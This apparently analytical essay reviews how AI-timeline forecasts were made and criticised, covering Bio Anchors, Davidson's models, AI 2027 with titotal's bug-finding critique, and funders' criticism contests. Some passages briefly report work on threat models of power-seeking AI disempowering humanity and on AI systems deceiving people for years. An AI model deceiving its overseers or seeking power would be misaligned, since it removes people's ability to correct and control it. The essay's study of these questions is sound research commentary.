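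Alexander reports that Davidson's model gives 2030 when Crox recalculates it with Epoch AI's numbers, but that date also depends on Crox's lower estimate of the computation required. Updating the growth rates alone moved full automation of the economy from 2040 to late 2034. Crox then lowered the computation required from 10³⁶ to 2 × 10³² FLOP, because he judged that AI systems of late 2024 could already automate around 2.5% of AI research tasks. With both changes, the model gave late 2028. He settled on a mean of 2030 after allowing for slower growth in spending and a range of scenarios. Crox called the change to the computation required the more debatable of the two, and said the automation figure was hard to ground in data.

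Cotra's model allows a rough check of Alexander's claim. The largest training run of 2020, for GPT-3, took about 10²³ FLOP. If effective compute grows by a factor of 10.7 a year from there, it reaches 3 × 10³⁴, the central estimate for the medium horizon anchor, in about 2031. This supports Alexander, but it also requires raising Cotra's cap on algorithmic progress, a correction he does not mention. She had capped that progress at a thousandfold for this anchor, and at 200% a year developers would hit the cap in a little over six years. With the cap in place, the date slips to about 2035.

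Alexander also rules out the short horizon anchor, arguing that AI systems can already do most tasks that take a person seconds and have not transformed the economy. He seems to confuse the length of a job with Cotra's horizon length, which concerns feedback during training. A model can learn from quick feedback and then complete much longer jobs. If developers get transformative AI mostly by training models to predict the next word, that will support a short horizon.

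### The case that the method failed

A reply to Alexander on LessWrong argued that Yudkowsky had been right about the method as well as the date. Its author compared Bio Anchors to a Fermi estimate, which multiplies several rough guesses. If five guesses are each off by a factor of two, the errors partly cancel, and the answer is typically off by less than a factor of five. But this works only if every guess has some connection to reality. The author thought the evolution anchor had none, because most of its computation comes from nematode worms, whose nervous systems have no obvious bearing on how much work it takes to design a mind.

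Alexander had defended the strange anchors by noting that the highest and lowest cancel out, leaving the forecast close to what the most plausible one gives alone. The rejoinder compares this to an economist who forecasts 2.5% growth after including the return of Christ and the arrival of generous aliens as extreme scenarios. Nobody would trust that economist, even though the middle of the forecast looks sensible. The comparison is unfair to Cotra, who had reasons for her anchors, but it is true that cancellation protects only the median. The nearer-term odds that mattered to Open Philanthropy depend heavily on how much weight the lowest anchors deserve.

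The author also saw the extra computation that models now use while answering as the sort of new paradigm Yudkowsky had predicted. A commenter replied that this computation had added about two years of progress almost for free, but that it soon becomes more expensive than hiring people and so changes the long-run trend very little. Alexander agrees that it matters but thinks its effect is too small to explain a twenty-year error.

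A commenter on Alexander's essay suspected that if Cotra had used a faster rate of algorithmic progress, she might have adjusted another input to keep her forecast date respectable, without meaning to deceive anyone. Alexander doubted this because Cotra had used the only recent study available and most of her other inputs held up. The commenter replied that her 2022 update shortened her timelines through about five changes, none of which simply raised the rate of algorithmic progress, so she clearly had other inputs to adjust. This shows that she could have made such an adjustment, but it doesn't show that she did.

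Yudkowsky deserves credit for saying in 2021 that the draft's dates were too late. He also argued that if deep learning would not succeed until the 2050s, researchers would probably find something better first, which was a sound reason to expect an earlier date. But he gave few numbers of his own. The best known is an even-odds bet on 2030 with the economist Bryan Caplan, which Alexander described in *Biological Anchors* as not totally serious.

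Forecasters can now check only one part of Cotra's method, the growth of effective compute, and a better measurement would have fixed most of the error there. Her estimate of the computation required remains untested. Alexander finds that the anchors match how far AI still seems to have to go, but this is an impression. Under Crox's adjustment, Davidson's requirement would be almost four orders of magnitude too high. If Crox is right, Kokotajlo's complaint about the compute requirement was as important as anyone's about the trends.

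### Where forecasts stand in 2026

In February 2026 Alexander described the usual range as the late 2020s to the 2040s. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* gives Kokotajlo's median for the full automation of coding as 2029 and his co-author Eli Lifland's as the early 2030s. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence about one year after his date, and Lifland about two years after his. For a milestone weaker than transformative AI, Cotra more recently gave a 25% chance by 2028 and even odds by 2031 or 2032. Her 2020 model had given about 5% by 2028 and around 10% by 2031 or 2032.

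## How later forecasting reports handled criticism

Cotra's colleagues at Open Philanthropy published three more long reports in 2021 and another in 2023, and collected criticism more formally than she had. In April 2025, Kokotajlo and four co-authors released *AI 2027* with its models and code, and paid people who found mistakes.

### Commissioned reviews

In March 2021 Davidson published *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, which sets aside technical questions about AI and uses the history of other technologies to estimate when it will arrive. The title of the Google Docs version includes "external/public draft 1". Critics can tell from the number that another version may follow, and anyone discussing the report can use it to specify which version they mean.

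Rich economies have grown by about 2% a year since 1900. According to Open Philanthropy, Davidson claimed in a June 2021 report on economic growth that AI could plausibly make that ten times faster by 2100, which economists were likely to doubt. Most readers can't judge this claim themselves, so the published exchanges with economists are especially useful.

Carlsmith came closest to combining an open draft with a formal review. In April 2021 he released a draft report on whether AI systems that seek power could permanently disempower humanity. Readers got the draft early, as they had with Cotra's, but Open Philanthropy then commissioned reviews of it as well. The reviewers answered set questions and gave rough probabilities, which Open Philanthropy preferred to words like "plausible". They could also send private remarks to one of Carlsmith's colleagues. Carlsmith wrote his replies into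 the reviews, and both are now public.

Aschenbrenner (2021), in *Alignment report reviewer questions*, thought people would probably be able to correct a misaligned system because rival institutions and other AI systems would restrain it. (Leopold Aschenbrenner later became known for predicting human-level AI by 2027.) He thought disaster would require either a very sudden jump in one system's abilities or many systems deceiving people in the same way for years. Carlsmith replied that humans have far more power than chimpanzees, even though no single human rules the world and people constantly compete with each other. The two therefore disagreed about whether people would remain competitive with whatever tools they could still control. Carlsmith also agreed that it was worth questioning his assumption that systems able to plan have an advantage over narrower tools.

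A drawback of the set questions was that reviewers could easily give a probability for each premise without questioning the structure of the argument. Carlsmith had estimated the risk at about 5% by multiplying the probabilities of several premises. Yudkowsky considers this a fallacy, since anyone who gives enough steps a moderate chance will get a small product. Carlsmith raised his estimate to above 10% in 2022, although Aschenbrenner's criticism had implied a lower one.

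### A year of checking

Davidson's 2023 report is about takeoff, meaning how quickly AI would go from being able to automate 20% of cognitive tasks to being able to automate all of them. He built on Cotra's method and added the effect of AI speeding up AI research. Someone who worked on the engineering recalled in a comment on Yudkowsky's December 2025 post that Davidson had the basic model and argument in a spreadsheet by December 2021. He then spent a year adding features, responding to feedback and testing whether the results were robust. The report was essentially finished well before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and Davidson published it about two months after ChatGPT's release.

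The former CHAI researcher considered but didn't believe the cynical explanation that Open Philanthropy held back a report suggesting short timelines until ChatGPT had made them respectable. The engineer's account supports that judgement.

Still, the delay left outsiders with only Cotra's model to argue about. Karnofsky was publicly defending Bio Anchors against Yudkowsky in the same month that Davidson had a working spreadsheet. Davidson's model eventually gave a date of about 2040, ten years earlier than Cotra's. An early release would have shown grant applicants and critics that the funder's staff were working on a model in which AI accelerates its own development.

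The year of checking produced a better-tested model and an interactive website, which Epoch AI built. But it did not catch the growth rates that Crox found to be far too low in a 2025 report card. Cotra's early release hadn't led to that correction either. Since both approaches missed the most important error, the case for waiting a year looks weak. Davidson could have posted the spreadsheet in December 2021 with a warning and kept testing it.

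### Who saw AI 2027 first

*AI 2027*, by a small forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, is a month-by-month story in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027 and, in one of two endings, kills nearly everyone. In AXRP's *50 – Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said he had written a first draft in early 2024, over a year before publication. The group finished its forecast of computing power early enough to use it in the story, but it forecast timelines and takeoff late in the process. By then, moving events back a year would have required a lot of rewriting, so these forecasts mainly explained the group's reasoning. Criticism of the timelines model was therefore unlikely to change the story, though it could change the group's views.

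Kokotajlo said about a hundred people from companies, universities, nonprofits and government had commented before release, though the website claimed "hundreds", according to titotal, the scenario's most thorough critic. The commenters included sceptics such as the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus. The authors sent Marcus the entire website, and he said he had read "a little piece" of it. A long list of reviewers doesn't prove that anyone checked the calculations, and in this case nobody caught a serious bug in a program of roughly 300 lines.

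Invited reviewers may also keep quiet if they expect authors to ignore them. The group had interviewed Yudkowsky for advice early on. When he saw the title "AI 2027", he thought it would hurt their credibility if 2027 passed uneventfully, but he said nothing because he expected complaining to be useless. Kokotajlo, who had initially preferred a different title, replied that the group would probably have changed it if Yudkowsky had objected.

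After publishing *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project offered to bet against sceptics. Its *AI 2027: Media, Reactions, Criticism* lists two confirmed bets, including one for $100 at even odds on whether AI would reach the "superhuman coder" milestone by the end of 2028. A superhuman coder can do any programming job that the best engineer at a leading AI company can, much faster and more cheaply. Such bets commit both sides to a definition and a judge, but they can't show which part of a forecasting model is wrong.

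### What titotal found

In June 2025 titotal, a pseudonymous computational physicist, published a critique of the timelines model almost as long as the original write-up. titotal had spent several weeks asking the authors about errors, and Lifland checked the critique for factual mistakes before it appeared. It still wrongly said that the write-up had left out one input, for which titotal later apologised. After titotal had written most of the critique, Lifland put a new version of the model on the website without announcing it. A version number and a list of changes would have helped here.

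The model is based on measurements by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR estimates an AI's time horizon, which is the length of the tasks it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long they take a person. The model uses an 80% success rate, starts from a horizon of 15 minutes in early 2025, and estimates when the horizon will be long enough for a superhuman coder. It then moves that date earlier to allow for AI speeding up research.

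| titotal's objection | The authors' answer | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Run backwards, the model implies that AI tools slowed research in 2022 | Eventually accepted; it was a bug | Fixed it, which made the median nine months later |
| The faster-than-exponential curve has little support | Rejected, though they had argued for it badly | Wrote a fuller argument and gave the curve more weight |
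| Companies releasing models sooner after training is no evidence for that curve | Accepted | Agreed to remove the argument |
| A widely shared graph did not come from the model | Accepted, but they thought it mattered less than titotal did | Added real model runs and a note |
| A curve fitted to benchmark scores never enters the simulation | It had informed their estimates, but they had explained this badly | Clarified the text, then dropped the benchmark from the next model |
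| The model has too many inputs for 11 data points | Rejected; they would have to guess at the omitted factors anyway | Kept a complex model |

The authors paid titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, $500 each. The authors' main defence was that people have to make decisions that depend on when AI arrives, and that intuition plus a flawed model is better than intuition alone. titotal didn't object to rough models as an exercise, but objected to people attaching one to a compelling story, presenting it as rigorous research and basing life decisions on it.

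Some readers had trusted the graphs more than they should have. One commenter said the forecast now looked like competent people's intuitions with curves chosen to match, which is a different kind of evidence from a simple extrapolation. Lifland mostly agreed. He had hesitated to add a prominent disclaimer because he feared people outside his community would dismiss the model altogether, though he admitted this might be motivated reasoning. The authors later added a disclaimer stating that the forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment".

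### An accepted error

The bug was in the calculation of how much AI speeds up research. Lifland estimated that AI multiplied the speed of progress by 1.1 in early 2025 and would multiply it by 8.5 once a superhuman coder existed. For the halfway point, the program took the geometric mean, √(1.1 × 8.5), or about 3.1.

Lifland had meant to apply this method only to the improvement over working without AI, which rises from 0.1 to 7.5. The geometric mean of those two numbers is about 0.87, so the multiplier at the halfway point should have been about 1.87. The program therefore simulated AI research as moving far too fast in the years before the superhuman coder arrived.

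titotal noticed the problem by running the model backwards. For 2022 it gave a multiplier of about 0.6, as if AI tools had been making researchers much slower. Yet Nikola Jurkovic, one of the forecasters, had written that such tools made progress on algorithms 3–30% faster between 2022 and 2024.

In their first response, the authors listed this part of the critique as a disagreement. They said they had not had time to examine it closely and that the speedup seemed intuitively reasonable. They later recognised the bug and conceded that they would have caught it if they had run the model backwards before publishing. Authors who classify criticism quickly can easily mistake an error for a difference of opinion.

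They also said at first that the critique would not significantly move their median, a sentence Lifland later edited. Fixing everything titotal and Johnson had raised, along with a few smaller problems, moved the model's median with Lifland's inputs from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to 30%. But Lifland's personal median was already 2030, partly because he expected the model to contain mistakes. Forecasters should publish such adjustments prominently, since his was more accurate than the model.

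### A disputed curve

The forecast gave a weight of around 40–45% to a curve on which each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. The first doubling takes 4.5 months, the next about 4.1, then 3.6, and so on. Infinitely many doublings take only 4.5 ÷ 0.1 = 45 months in total, so the horizon becomes infinite in less than four years.

The choice of curve can halve the forecast time to a superhuman coder. Lifland thought such a coder would need a time horizon of about ten years, or 20,000 working hours, which is roughly 16 doublings from 15 minutes. If every doubling takes 4.5 months, this takes about six years. If the first takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, it takes about three. Both figures leave out the effect of AI on research.

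Lifland mainly argues that a system better than people at every task would have no upper limit on its time horizon, since METR measures horizons by what people can do. If AI ever gets that good, its time horizon must at some point grow faster than exponentially. He adds that long projects depend on general skills such as planning and noticing mistakes, so an AI that can manage a one-year project may need to learn little more to manage a two-year one.

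titotal did not accept that time horizons should ever become infinite, and noted that the authors had not been willing to endorse this argument when they published the model. They had written that it was unclear how much it showed about the range they were forecasting. The data could not decide the matter either. titotal fitted two curves with three adjustable numbers each to METR's measurements. They matched the past about equally well, but by 2030 one predicted an infinite horizon and the other a horizon of a few months.

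titotal also pointed out that the date at which the authors' curve becomes infinite doesn't depend on the starting horizon. A model that could manage only a nanosecond's work in 2025 would get there just as soon. The authors replied that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling time, because a weaker AI would be at an earlier, slower point on the same curve. That is a fair answer, but it means that users cannot sensibly change one of these inputs without the other.

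The data available in 2025 could not settle the shape of the curve, as titotal argued. Lifland's argument makes some eventual acceleration likely but gives little indication of when it would begin. He guessed that this would happen at horizons somewhere between weeks and months, and he admitted that the chosen curve accelerated too early. He still concluded that he should have given faster-than-exponential growth a probability above 45%.

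### The revised model

The authors released a new model on 30 December 2025, with a website where readers can change the inputs. On Lifland's central estimates, the superhuman coder arrived about five years later than in the old model with the accelerating curve. Most of the change came from the authors' own new assumptions that ideas get harder to find, that experiments need scarce computation, and that companies' computing power and staff will grow more slowly. Reducing AI's modeled effect on research added two years, and the bug titotal found explains only part of that.

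The new model kept the disputed curve, which still made a large difference. Kokotajlo found that switching to ordinary exponential growth, with his other inputs unchanged, would move his forecast for the full automation of coding from 2029 to 2034. When a reader asked titotal to assess the new model, titotal was reluctant to repeat the process and wanted the authors to show first that the model fitted real data. A thorough critique takes weeks of unpaid work, and $500 is unlikely to persuade someone to repeat it for every version.

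In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for the automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In its next update, AI Futures Project called uncertainty about the curve a huge weakness of the time-horizon method and gave most weight to another measure, how much AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo put the current speedup at 2x. He assumed that full automation corresponds to 20x and that the gain over working without AI (the speedup minus 1) doubles every five months. The gain then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months. AI Futures Project also estimated that AI was progressing at 70–90% of the pace in *AI 2027*, which is much closer than one would expect from the flaws in the original model.

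### Prizes for changing a funder's mind

Funders have also offered large prizes for criticism. In September 2022 the Future Fund, a charity financed by the founders of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, offered up to $1.5 million for arguments that substantially changed its forecasts about AI in either direction. It gave a 20% chance of human-level AI by 2043. The contest ended when FTX collapsed that November.

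Open Philanthropy ran a replacement contest in 2023 with $225,000 in prizes. Yudkowsky later claimed that all the money had predictably gone to people arguing for longer timelines and lower risk. In his view, a cautious institution that likes to see itself as daring will reward critics who say it is too daring.

One of the two top prizes went to Basil Halperin, Trevor Chow and Zachary Mazlish, who argued that low interest rates showed financial markets did not expect transformative AI within 30 years. The other went to Quintin Pope, who argued that human evolution gives no reason to expect a sudden, dangerous jump in AI's abilities. The other four winners argued that deceptive AI is unlikely by default, that AI trained to imitate people is probably safe, that historical comparisons suggest a low risk of takeover, and that properly accounting for uncertainty makes low-risk futures more likely.

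Yudkowsky added that reality had turned out to be the opposite. That is a reasonable criticism of the essay about interest rates, since most forecasters now expect transformative AI much sooner. But the other five winners wrote about risk, and nobody can yet check whether they were too optimistic.

When Open Philanthropy announced the results, it said that the judges did not endorse every conclusion and had sometimes rewarded a clear argument for a view they rejected. Yudkowsky had brought up the contest in a dispute about superforecasters, people with strong records of prediction. He suspected that their forecasts had also drifted towards what the funder wanted. The commenter he was arguing with replied that in 2022 superforecasters had expected the largest training run of 2024 to cost $35 million, while Cotra had forecast runs of $1 billion by 2025. The commenter argued that forecasters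 trying to please Open Philanthropy would have predicted faster progress, and thought it more likely that almost everyone had underestimated AI. The contest results may have a similar explanation, if most of the people who disagreed with Open Philanthropy in 2023 thought it was too worried. Testing this would require comparing the winning essays with the losing ones.
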